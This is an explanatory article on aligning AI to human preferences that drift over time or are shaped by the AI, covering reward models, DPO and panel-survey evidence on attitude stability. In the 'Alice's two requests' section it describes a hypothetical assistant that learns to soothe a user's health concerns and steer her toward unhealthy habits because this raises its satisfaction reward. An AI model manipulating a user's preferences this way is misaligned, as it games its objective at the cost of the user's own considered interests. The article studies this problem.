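# Aligning AI to preferences that change over time and under the AI's own influence

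## How AI systems learn preferences, and the assumption that preferences stand still

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Nobody can write down everything people want from a chatbot, so developers work largely from examples. They show people answers from a model, ask which answer is better, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. The training therefore uses stated preferences, which are what people say they want or choose when asked. These preferences may differ from what people do and from what they would want after thinking it over.

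People also answer questions about their preferences differently from one day to the next, and they change their minds over the years. Many now spend hours a week with AI systems trained on such answers, and those systems may change people's preferences too. Preference drift is change over time in what a person or population prefers, whatever the cause. Induced preference change is the part of that drift that an AI system causes. When either leads a person to give two different answers, the usual training methods don't address which one should count.

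### From comparisons to scores

A preference dataset is a collection of human ratings or comparisons of AI answers. To build one, a developer typically shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks them to pick one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several variants. Some interfaces use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, though the researchers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training. In other interfaces, people rate a single answer from 1 to 5, and a developer can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Chat products also collect thumbs up and thumbs down from their users. For the best-known models, most of the human data comes from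 paid professionals who follow detailed instructions, and AI models acting as judges now supply some of the other preference data.

A choice in such a dataset means only that the person found one answer better than the other, so the chosen answer can still be wrong.

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a model trained on a preference dataset to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it return a single number, the score, for a given prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links scores to choices. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person picks A is

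P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the pick. If A scores 4 instead, its chance rises to 95%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give 73% again. The formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of fixed underlying strengths, and so it leaves room for people to pick the weaker answer now and then.

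Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, the training program uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the choice the person made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The program reduces the penalty through small adjustments, repeated over the whole dataset, which raise the scores of chosen answers and lower the scores of rejected ones.

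In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. The language model then answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are accurate only for the kinds of answers the reward model has seen, and because without it the language model can end up repeating a few high-scoring replies. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages, and Lambert associates it mainly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify, while a separate kind of reinforcement learning handles problems with checkable answers.

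*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The method still implicitly gives each answer a score, which measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce that answer than the original model was.

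### A score without a date

Both methods start from what Rafailov and colleagues call a "static dataset of comparisons". Each entry contains a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A company may well store the date and the rater's identity too, but the standard formulas use neither. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score in January and in June.

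Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to choices made at different times can hide a change in preference. Suppose a person compares the same two answers ten times in January and picks A nine times, then compares them ten times in June and picks B nine times. Fitted to the January choices alone, the model puts A ahead by 2.2 points. Fitted to the June choices alone, it puts B ahead by 2.2 points. Fitted to all twenty choices, it scores the answers equally, as it would for someone with no preference who picked each answer half the time, even though this person had a firm preference in each month.

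The reward model's scoring rule does not depend on what the system did earlier. In a long conversation, the prompt includes the earlier turns, so the reward model can give an answer a lower score for contradicting one of them. But it receives those turns only as text. If they have changed what the user wants, it still scores answers by the standard that the people who supplied the comparisons held when they supplied them.

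Lambert traces the assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in control problems, where a designer might reward a machine for using little energy. There, the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. But human preferences "constantly drift", and the drift may begin during data collection. A rater's standards can shift over a long run of examples, while the fitting procedure treats each judgment as independent of earlier ones.

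The people whose choices train a model are often not the people who use it. A reward model fitted to paid raters may therefore predict a particular user's preferences poorly from the start, and the preferences of both raters and users can drift afterward.

### Three reasons for two different answers

When a person answers the same question differently on two dates, the cause may be measurement error, which is variation in answers that does not come from a change in the attitude being measured. The rater may have misread a response, clicked the wrong button, or chosen arbitrarily between two very similar responses. Developers can reduce this error by repeating the question and averaging the answers if the errors fall evenly on both sides. If a rater consistently favors whichever response appears first on the screen, averaging does not help, and the developer has to shuffle the order or rewrite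 the question.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even this is too simple, since some inconsistent answers come from people with no opinion to report (non-attitudes), while others are constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes. Constructed preferences still carry some information. For example, a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defensibly train on it. In Bradley-Terry terms, that rater puts A ahead by 1.1 points. However, non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look much the same in the data.

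The second possibility is that the person has really changed, and would have done so without any AI system. People age, move, have children, fall ill, and tire of things. Averaging their old and new answers is then a mistake, because the resulting compromise may suit neither the earlier person nor the later one. Developers can instead collect newer answers and give them more weight. They already gather fresh comparisons, but they do so because a model learns more from comparisons of its own recent answers than from comparisons of another model's. Lambert mentions fourteen stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. However, people sometimes make a resolution because they expect to want something else later, so newer answers are not automatically more authoritative.

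An AI system can itself change a user's preferences. Imagine a user who in January likes blunt criticism of her essays, spends five months with an assistant that praises everything, and by June finds blunt criticism unpleasant. Fresh data does not correct for this, because it accurately reflects her June preference. Training on it raises the score of praise and helps produce a successor that praises more. To address this, a developer has to judge the influence as well as the resulting preference, and may have to change what the system is trained to maximise. Some influence is welcome. People go to a tutor or a therapist partly to change what they want, and the same holds for software that does those jobs.

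Determining whether an AI caused a change in someone's preferences requires a baseline for comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. The natural course of a person's preferences is how they would develop under that policy, and the AI influences them if it makes them develop differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is hard to apply. When someone uses an assistant every day, nobody can observe how that person's preferences would have developed without it.

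When a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, the two answers alone cannot show whether the cause is measurement error, a change that would have happened anyway, or a change the AI system induced. Asking the question again after a short interval, before the person's preferences can have changed much, gives a rough estimate of measurement error. If answers given further apart disagree by more than that, the excess points to drift. To find out how much of the drift a system induced, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, ideally by assigning people to the two groups at random.

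### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues open with a case that shows why the cause of a preference change matters. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

There is a decent argument for following either of Alice's requests. The earlier Alice anticipated this situation, and an instruction to refuse is useless if it lapses the first time it applies. The later Alice is an adult deciding about her own dinner, and an assistant that overrides her because of an old message gives her past self authority over her. Standard training does not settle the matter on principle. With a personal reward model, the assistant refuses if the developer fitted the model to her answers on the first date, and places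 the order if the developer waited until the second. With a reward model fitted to paid raters, the outcome depends on what strangers think an assistant should do with a customer like her.

In the second version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health brings more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and routinely goes along with her eating badly. Alice ends up sincerely content, but her earlier self would have been horrified and called it manipulation. Asking Alice how she feels about the outcome doesn't help much, because the assistant has changed the attitude that would shape her answer. Should the assistant serve the earlier Alice or the later one, and does it matter that it helped shape the later one?

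The answer depends somewhat on what changed in Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone rates one thing above another. A belief concerns a matter of fact. Preferences can depend on beliefs, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may drop the preference once she stops believing it. If Alice's doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was a mistake, she still wants to be healthy and only her belief has changed. The assistant can then take the new request at face value. If the assistant had falsely told her the diagnosis was a mistake, she would make the same request for a much worse reason.

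Moods and bodily states such as hunger also alter choices, usually for a short while. After a bad day, Alice may want fries at eleven at night and regret them by morning, and her first instruction was presumably meant for evenings like that. A value, as we use the word here, is a more general standard that a person applies across many choices, such as caring about health or about being free to decide for oneself. (In reinforcement learning, the word has an unrelated meaning, an estimate of future reward.) If Alice has come to care less about a long life and more about enjoying the one she has, that is a deeper change than a craving. The question of who or what caused the change seems most pressing for changes of this kind.

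Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning rewards absorb beliefs, moods and mistakes along with preferences, because the methods assume that people choose more or less sensibly and with full information. Such a method may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects their evaluations, and they doubt that anyone can completely separate its parts. Some theorists hold that underlying preferences never change, only the beliefs and circumstances around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments against this view, including the ordinary experience of outgrowing what one loved as a child.

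In surveys and persuasion experiments, a changed answer can reflect a change in beliefs, values, or passing circumstances. Someone who says in March that she supports a carbon tax and in September that she opposes it may have changed her view of how the tax would affect prices, or of how much the climate matters compared with prices. Or she may have just paid a heating bill before answering the second time.

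## What panel surveys show about the stability of stated preferences

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people at several dates, called waves, so researchers can see who changed their answers. Polls that sample different people each time show only the totals, which can hide these changes. If polls in March and September both find that half the public supports a carbon tax, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a fifth of the public moved from support to opposition while another fifth moved the other way.

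In *The Stability of Behavioral (and Other) Measures*, Snowberg, Chapman and colleagues (2023) gave a representative sample of Americans the same survey repeatedly over a year. The survey included political questions and choices with real money at stake. The overall distribution of choices stayed very stable, but individuals' choices could vary considerably.

Researchers often measure this movement by test-retest agreement, the share of people who give the same answer again. That share depends heavily on the number of options. *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes* (Kustov, Laaker and Reller, 2020) examined nine panels, in which the share repeating their first answer ranged from 32% on a question with seven options to 89% on a question with two. Many researchers therefore prefer a correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else and 0 when the first answers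 don't help predict the later ones. But a correlation doesn't detect change that everyone shares. If an AI assistant made all its users fonder of praise by the same amount, the correlation between their answers before and after would still be 1.

### Opinions or guesses?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse guessed that 90% of members of Congress would keep their side over the same period. The correlations between waves were roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for policy questions and above 0.7 for party loyalty. Answers were least stable on how far government, rather than private business, should be involved in things like housing and electricity. Converse suspected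 that most people had never thought about this before the interviewer raised it.

The correlations over four years were also about as high as those over two. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the four-year correlations should have been lower. Converse inferred that one group of the public held fixed opinions and another had no opinion and answered more or less at random. He called these random answers non-attitudes. If 40% of people never change their answers and the other 60% toss a coin at every interview, the correlation between any two waves will be about 0.4, however far apart they are.

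There is another explanation for the same numbers, and seeing it takes a little algebra.

### Separating error from change with three waves

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise described a way to split the correlation between survey answers into two parts, reliability and stability, using the same question asked in three waves. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude; the rest is measurement error. Stability, s, is the correlation between people's real attitudes at two dates. Researchers can't observe either directly, only the correlations between answers: r12 for waves 1 and 2, r23 for waves 2 and 3, and r13 for waves 1 and 3.

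Error weakens each observed correlation by the factor R, so

r12 = R × s12 and r23 = R × s23

Between waves 1 and 3 the attitude has had two intervals in which to change. The comparison still involves only two sets of answers, so error weakens it by R just once:

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves the reliability:

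R = r12 × r23 / r13

The stabilities follow as s12 = r13 / r23 and s23 = r13 / r12.

If r12 = r23 = 0.60 and r13 = 0.54, the reliability is 0.36 / 0.54, or 0.67, and the stability between neighboring waves is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. The 0.60 alone would make preferences look less stable than they are, because most of the drop from 1 to 0.60 must have come from error, which does not build up over time. If real change had caused the whole drop, a second interval of the same length would have lowered the correlation to 0.36, but it fell only to 0.54.

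If all three correlations are 0.40, a pattern like Converse's, the formula gives a reliability of 0.40 and a stability of exactly 1. Converse concluded that a majority had no opinion, but these estimates imply that the whole public has perfectly fixed opinions and that the question measures them very poorly. Christopher Achen made an argument of this kind in 1975. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) recounts his argument that ambiguous questions could produce the instability Converse had observed, and that correcting for measurement error revealed widespread stability.

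The method makes the strong assumptions that reliability is the same in every wave, that a person's error in one wave is unrelated to their error in the next, and that the attitude in wave 3 depends on earlier attitudes only through wave 2. Kustov and colleagues point out that the assumptions about error can fail because people may get better at answering a question as they grow familiar with it, or may misread the same phrase every time. The formula counts a repeated misreading as part of the attitude. Researchers also cannot check whether the model fits, because it uses all three correlations to estimate three unknowns.

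A deeper problem, which better data would not fix, is that the formula counts anything that disappears before the next wave as error. If a woman sincerely opposes immigration for a month after an alarming news story and then returns to her usual view, her answer that month counts as noise, just as a random answer from someone with no opinion would.

### Answers that people put together on the spot

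John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that much of the noise is of this more meaningful kind. On their account, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone may think both that welfare helps children and that it discourages work, and her answer depends on which thought the previous question reminded her of.

Psychologists had already found something similar in much simpler choices. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. They reversed their preference because the question took a different form, and they had no time to change their minds in between. Slovic and others came to describe such preferences as constructed.

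This makes a corrected correlation harder to interpret. If a person draws from the same mixed pool of considerations year after year, the average of many answers will be steady even though no single answer reflects a settled opinion. A preference dataset with one judgment per comparison would contain only one draw from that pool for each comparison.

### Averaging many questions

Achen's correction relied on a statistical model. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used a more direct method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions about the same area of policy, so that errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel. They found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers, and concluded that most people hold stable policy opinions, at least on broad areas such as economic policy.

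Freeder and colleagues reproduced the finding that averaging answers to several questions makes them more stable over time. Among 475 Americans interviewed in 1972 and again in 1976, answers to a single economic question had an average correlation of 0.43 between the two years. Averaging four questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities, raised the correlation to 0.61. With 25 economic questions, asked in 1992 and 1996, it reached 0.86 among the fifth of people who knew most about politics. Among the fifth who knew least, it rose from 0.22 for one question to 0.52 for all 25.

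But averaging cancels noise from any source, including random answers and passing considerations, so the rise in the correlation cannot show that the noise came from bad questions. Researchers had tried to settle this by comparing people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little, reasoning that an ambiguous question should confuse both. The results were mixed. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation for the four-question average rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable.

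Freeder and colleagues tested whether people could say which candidate or party stood to the left of the other on each issue, because they thought general knowledge was the wrong thing to measure. They counted people as knowing this only if they got it right in both waves. Among people in the 1972–76 panel who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between their own positions four years apart was 0.88. Among those who placed them correctly on none, it was 0.36. Across six American and British comparisons, most of them spanning three to five years, the averages were 0.82 and 0.34.

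This difference is hard to explain by ambiguous wording alone, since everyone answered the same questions. It also remained when Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions with the same person's answers on issues where they didn't, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to some people answering more carefully than others. The extra stability was concentrated among people who agreed with their party. On most issues, people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it did not have stable views at all. Exceptions included abortion and marijuana, where people seem to need little political information to hold a steady view.

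Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given policy issue. The range depends on the threshold for "stable" (they used a correlation of about 0.70), and they do not claim that knowing the parties' positions causes stability. Someone who cares a great deal about health insurance may, for that reason, both keep the same opinion for decades and learn where the parties stand. Still, their comparison makes it hard to blame the instability mostly on the questionnaire. Poor questions hide a fair amount of stability, but many people's opinions really are unstable.

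### Lasting change or return to a settled position

In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) describe rival accounts of how opinions change. In some models, people construct responses during the interview, borrowing from opinion leaders. In others, people hold real opinions and revise them when they learn something new. In still others, people keep the opinions they have, so public opinion changes only as one generation replaces another.

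These accounts lead to different predictions for surveys with three or more waves. If people revise their opinions and the revisions last, the most recent answer should best predict the next one. If people depart briefly from a settled position and then return to it, an answer from years ago should predict the next answer almost as well as last year's does.

Attitudes to immigration fit the second pattern closely. Kustov and colleagues used panels from the United States and six European countries, each with three to eleven waves. In the Dutch panel, which followed 1,730 people from 2008 to 2017, 58% gave the same answer after one year and 50% did after nine. If agreement had kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would have been under 1% after nine years. The correlation between answers nine years apart was 0.51 for single questions and 0.72 for the average of six. Kustov and colleagues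 could apply a fuller statistical correction for error in three panels, and in all three the estimated stability from one wave to the next was close to 1.

These panels covered the financial crisis, the arrival of large numbers of refugees in Europe and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Kustov and colleagues found that attitudes toward immigration moved a little and soon went back. If events could easily change these attitudes for good, these ones should have done so. Kustov and colleagues suggest that such events change how much immigration matters to voters more than they change what voters think of it. Laws and social norms stayed fairly constant in most of these countries, so the study does not rule out lasting change under different ones.

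Younger people's views were less stable in the Dutch panel, with a nine-year correlation of 0.54 for people under 30 and 0.75 for everyone else. Political interest made less difference (0.78 for those very interested in news and politics, 0.70 for the rest), which seems to conflict with the findings about party knowledge. But Freeder and colleagues consider general measures like interest a poor substitute for knowing the parties' positions, and immigration may be one of the easier issues, like abortion.

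Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, estimated how quickly people's attitudes return to their usual level after a temporary shift. They used a British panel of 86,816 people, interviewed five or six times each on average between 2014 and 2019. When something raised or lowered a person's trust in members of Parliament, half the effect was gone in about ten days. For the belief that politics responds to people like oneself, it took about a month. Because interviews were usually months apart, the exact figures depend on the assumption that a shock fades at a constant rate. Events that moved everyone together, such as elections and scandals, accounted for about a third of the variation in most of these attitudes. A correlation would not have detected these shared shifts.

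Nepaul and Stern also analyzed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Lasting characteristics of the person explained about 60% of the variation in party identification. For opinions on immigrants and on military, welfare and environmental spending, between 66% and 82% of the variation came from short-lived sources. The immigration question was the least stable of all, which seems to conflict with the nine-panel result. Part of the explanation is that the survey measured each of these opinions with a single question, and error affects single-question measures most. Nepaul and Stern cannot tell how much of the short-lived variation is error and how much comes from people responding to whatever is on their minds.

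Some attitudes drift over a few years. A German panel study of 5,333 people measured populist attitudes, meaning roughly the belief that politics pits a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. The correlation was 0.71 between the first two waves, in the late summer and autumn of 2017, and 0.59 between the first wave and the last, in early 2021. If nobody's real attitude changed between the first two waves, then 0.71 is the measure's reliability, and dividing 0.59 by it gives a correlation of about 0.83 between people's real attitudes three and a half years apart. Two thirds of the respondents moved at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and taking neither side, compared with 39% who made such a move when reporting how interested they were in politics.

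### Attitudes to risk and to waiting

Economists usually assume that a person's willingness to take risks, or to wait for a larger reward, stays the same over time. *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) tested this with a Dutch household survey that asked people every year how much they agreed with statements about saving, investing and planning ahead. The analysis covers 2,964 people for risk aversion and 1,473 for patience.

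From one year to the next, the raw coefficients were about 0.70 for risk aversion and 0.65 for patience. Salamanca corrected for measurement error by using answers from two years earlier to predict the previous year's, which in its simplest form is the three-wave calculation r13 / r12. This raised the coefficients to 0.97 and 0.98. Measurement error accounted for about 30% of the variation in the risk index and 36% in the patience index.

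The difference grows large over several years. A yearly correlation of 0.70 implies a correlation of 0.17 after five years, which would make a person's old answers nearly useless. A yearly correlation of 0.97 implies 0.86. Salamanca checked these predictions against answers given up to fifteen years apart for risk aversion and ten for patience, and the corrected estimates fit those answers well. A formal test still rejected complete stability for risk aversion, and stricter tests often rejected it for patience too. Extreme events can also have lasting effects. One earlier study that Salamanca reviews found persistent changes in risk preferences after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

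Snowberg and colleagues collected both people's descriptions of their attitude to risk and their choices when money was at stake. The self-descriptions tended to be more stable than the choices, and the two were largely uncorrelated. So a person can describe herself as cautious year after year while her choices between bets vary, and it isn't obvious which of these is her risk preference. Simpler tasks could make choices more stable, and the best single predictor of a person's stability was their score on a short IQ test, which suggests that some of the variation came from people struggling with the task.

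Correcting for measurement error also matters for choice tasks. *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* reports on 25 biases, such as systematic mistakes in judging risks and rewards, in a representative sample tested twice, three years apart. The uncorrected correlations between the two tests were moderate, but they were much higher when the researchers used a person's other biases to correct for error in each one.

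### When the interview changes the opinion

All this evidence comes from people who answered the same questions repeatedly, and doing so may have affected what they think. Someone who has never considered asylum policy might answer a question about it in March, notice an article on it in April, and have a firmer view by September. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) gives the standard explanation, the "cognitive stimulus hypothesis", in which a survey prompts people to reflect on its topics. If reflection hardens opinions, panels will make the public look more settled than it is, but if it changes them, panels will show drift that would not have happened without the survey.

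To detect conditioning, researchers can compare people who answer on the same date but have taken part for different lengths of time. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) did this with the 2006, 2008 and 2010 waves and found convincing evidence of bias in at least some questions. Pew Research Center found no sign that membership of its American panel had biased its estimates of party loyalty, voting, news consumption or political discussion, although members became slightly more likely to register to vote. Pew's staff had picked the questions they thought most at risk, so the result is fairly reassuring for the subjects they covered. But those subjects are mostly habits and long-held loyalties, and opinions on unfamiliar subjects are more likely to form during the survey.

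Snowberg and colleagues likewise found that repeated exposure to their choice tasks made people's choices more stable. Comparing two chatbot answers is probably more like an unfamiliar choice task than like naming the political party one supports. If so, a rater's consistency after months of practice may be a poor guide to how consistent an ordinary user would be.

### Stable opinions that follow a party

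Even a stable opinion may have little to do with what a person cares about. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, tested the common assumption that lasting opinions express deeper values, using data from 21,243 people in Germany (2017–2021) and 1,321 in the Netherlands (2013–2023). Dias called an opinion principled if it matched the basic values a person had reported on joining the panel. For example, support for making asylum easier to obtain would be a principled opinion for someone who put great weight on the welfare of others.

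In the Dutch panel, 84% of principled opinions stayed on the same side of the issue at the next wave, compared with 71% of the others. Agreement with one's party made a bigger difference. In Germany, an opinion in line with the person's party was 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side. Matching the person's values added about 7 points for people who disagreed with their party and only 2 for those who agreed.

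Dias concludes that stable opinions reflect imitation of parties much more than consistency with values. The evidence for imitation is not quite conclusive, since Dias inferred each party's position from the majority view among its members, and some people may have joined a party because it already shared their opinion. Dias also accepts that a principled person should sometimes change her mind. For example, a German who cares about security might want higher defense spending one year but, after a large increase, see no need for more the next.

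A political party can keep people's opinions stable, and an AI assistant that gives the same view every day might do the same to its users. A panel survey of those users would then show stable preferences, even though the assistant was causing the stability. So a developer cannot assume that the preferences people repeat most consistently are the ones they would most want an AI system to respect.

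### Which preferences last

The correlations below cover different intervals and different kinds of question, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Preference | Time between answers | As measured | Corrected or averaged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification, US | Mostly 2 to 4 years | 0.75 to 0.85 | Not reported | Freeder and colleagues |
| Immigration, Netherlands | 9 years | 0.51 (one question) | 0.72 (average of six) | Kustov and colleagues |
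| Economic policy, people who know the parties' positions | Mostly 3 to 5 years | 0.82 (four questions) | 0.88 | Freeder and colleagues |
| Economic policy, people who do not | Mostly 3 to 5 years | 0.34 (four questions) | 0.36 | Freeder and colleagues |
| Financial risk aversion, Netherlands | 1 year | 0.70 (six questions) | 0.97 | Salamanca |
| Patience, Netherlands | 1 year | 0.65 (ten questions) | 0.98 | Salamanca |

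Party loyalty lasts for years even when researchers measure it with a single question. The same is true of interest in politics and of basic values such as concern for others or for social order, according to the research that Dias reviews. Attitudes to immigration, financial risk and waiting are nearly as durable, but this shows only when researchers average several questions or correct for measurement error. Populist attitudes and choices between bets fall somewhere in the middle. Opinions on economic policy are the least durable in the table when people don't know where the parties stand, and correcting for measurement error barely changes that. People judging which of two AI answers is better often have no party position to guide them.

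Shifts in opinion that fade within weeks are usually departures from a person's normal position. After a scandal, for example, someone's trust in politicians may fall sharply and recover by the following month. A single survey taken in between would record her trust at its low point, and her answer wouldn't show that the drop was temporary.

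## Repeated human judgments in AI preference data, from days to two years

People who label data for AI developers judge which of two replies is better or how harmful a request is, which are different questions from those in panel surveys. Most preference datasets record one answer per person per question, so they can't show whether the person would answer the same way next week. A few research groups have asked the same people the same questions again, after intervals of minutes to two years.

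### Choosing between kidney patients

The most thorough short-term studies asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a moral choice that a hospital might one day hand to an AI system. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports both studies, one with 30 participants and the other with 82. Each participant saw 60 pairs of invented patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognize them.

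On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the second study repeated their own usual choice about 99% of the time. On pairs that divided people, participants across the two studies chose differently from usual 10% to 18% of the time on average. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice in a pop-up and took back under 2% of them.

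In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version. They started with 1,410 people and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart. Each patient now had eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, drinking habits and criminal record. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so each participant judged each pair roughly six to ten times.

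Response stability is the share of those judgments in which a person picked the patient they picked more often. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. The measure can't fall below 50%, and a person who tossed a coin for each of ten judgments would average about 62%, because one side usually comes up more than five times.

Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. At the 20% rate, a person's answers on any two occasions would match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for picking the usual patient twice, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for picking the other one twice).

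People departed from their usual answer more often when they found a pair difficult, weighed many features, or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the instability comes from how people deliberate and is more than random noise. The pattern fits the idea of constructed preferences, but the Bradley-Terry formula also predicts more switching when two patients seem nearly equal.

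Their other measure, model stability, concerns the reasoning behind the choices. For each person and each session, the researchers fitted a small statistical model to the 60 choices, which estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then applied the models from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated how often the predictions matched, beyond what chance would produce:

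model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Monday's model and Wednesday's model agree on 80% of pairs, and chance would give 50%, the model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A person can change her answers on a few close pairs and still have high model stability, as long as she weights the features about the same way.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). This is better evidence of real change than the switching on repeated pairs, since pure noise should be about as large after two days as after eight. But the correlation is weak, and the interval explains only 1% to 2% of the variation. Sixty choices are also few for estimating eight weights, so much of the disagreement between any two sessions is probably estimation error.

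Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure; 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. These counts don't measure how common instability is, because a split at the median always labels about half the people unstable on each measure. People with stable responses relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. People who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and changing their weights. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't learn why someone changed from choices alone and need to ask for reasons as well.

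People with unstable preferences were also harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices together, but this model was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

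Most of that gap could exist without anyone changing their mind. If someone departs from her usual choice 20% of the time at random, no model can be right about her more than 80% of the time. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the networks' errors rose with the number of judgments since training, clearly so in three of four tests. This is better evidence than the gap that the labels had become outdated. However, the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over a week or two, and a transplant doctor's views could develop quite differently over a career.

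### Choosing between chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest that is closer to the comparisons used to train chatbots. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

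The ten people preferred the same answer both times in 68% of comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, and the range may be wider because all the judgments came from only ten people. The difference in rates between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

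The researchers still used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model, which predicted 73% of them. If people repeat a strong preference 74% of the time, even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would match only about 85% of the recorded preferences. Perhaps half of the reward model's errors therefore come from variation in people's own answers.

Much of the disagreement that appears after three days may already be there when people answer twice in one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked with four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and scored each one from 0 to 100. The chatbot a person ranked first was also the one they scored highest only 69% of the time, although they gave both answers at the end of the same conversations. Guessing among four chatbots would give 25%, so this figure isn't strictly comparable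 with the three-day one.

### Conflicting scores within two datasets

Some datasets contain unplanned repeated judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues, who want developers to treat non-attitudes differently from constructed preferences, looked for examples of both in two datasets. For PRISM, collected in 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline, and had 100 people score them all from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

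Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

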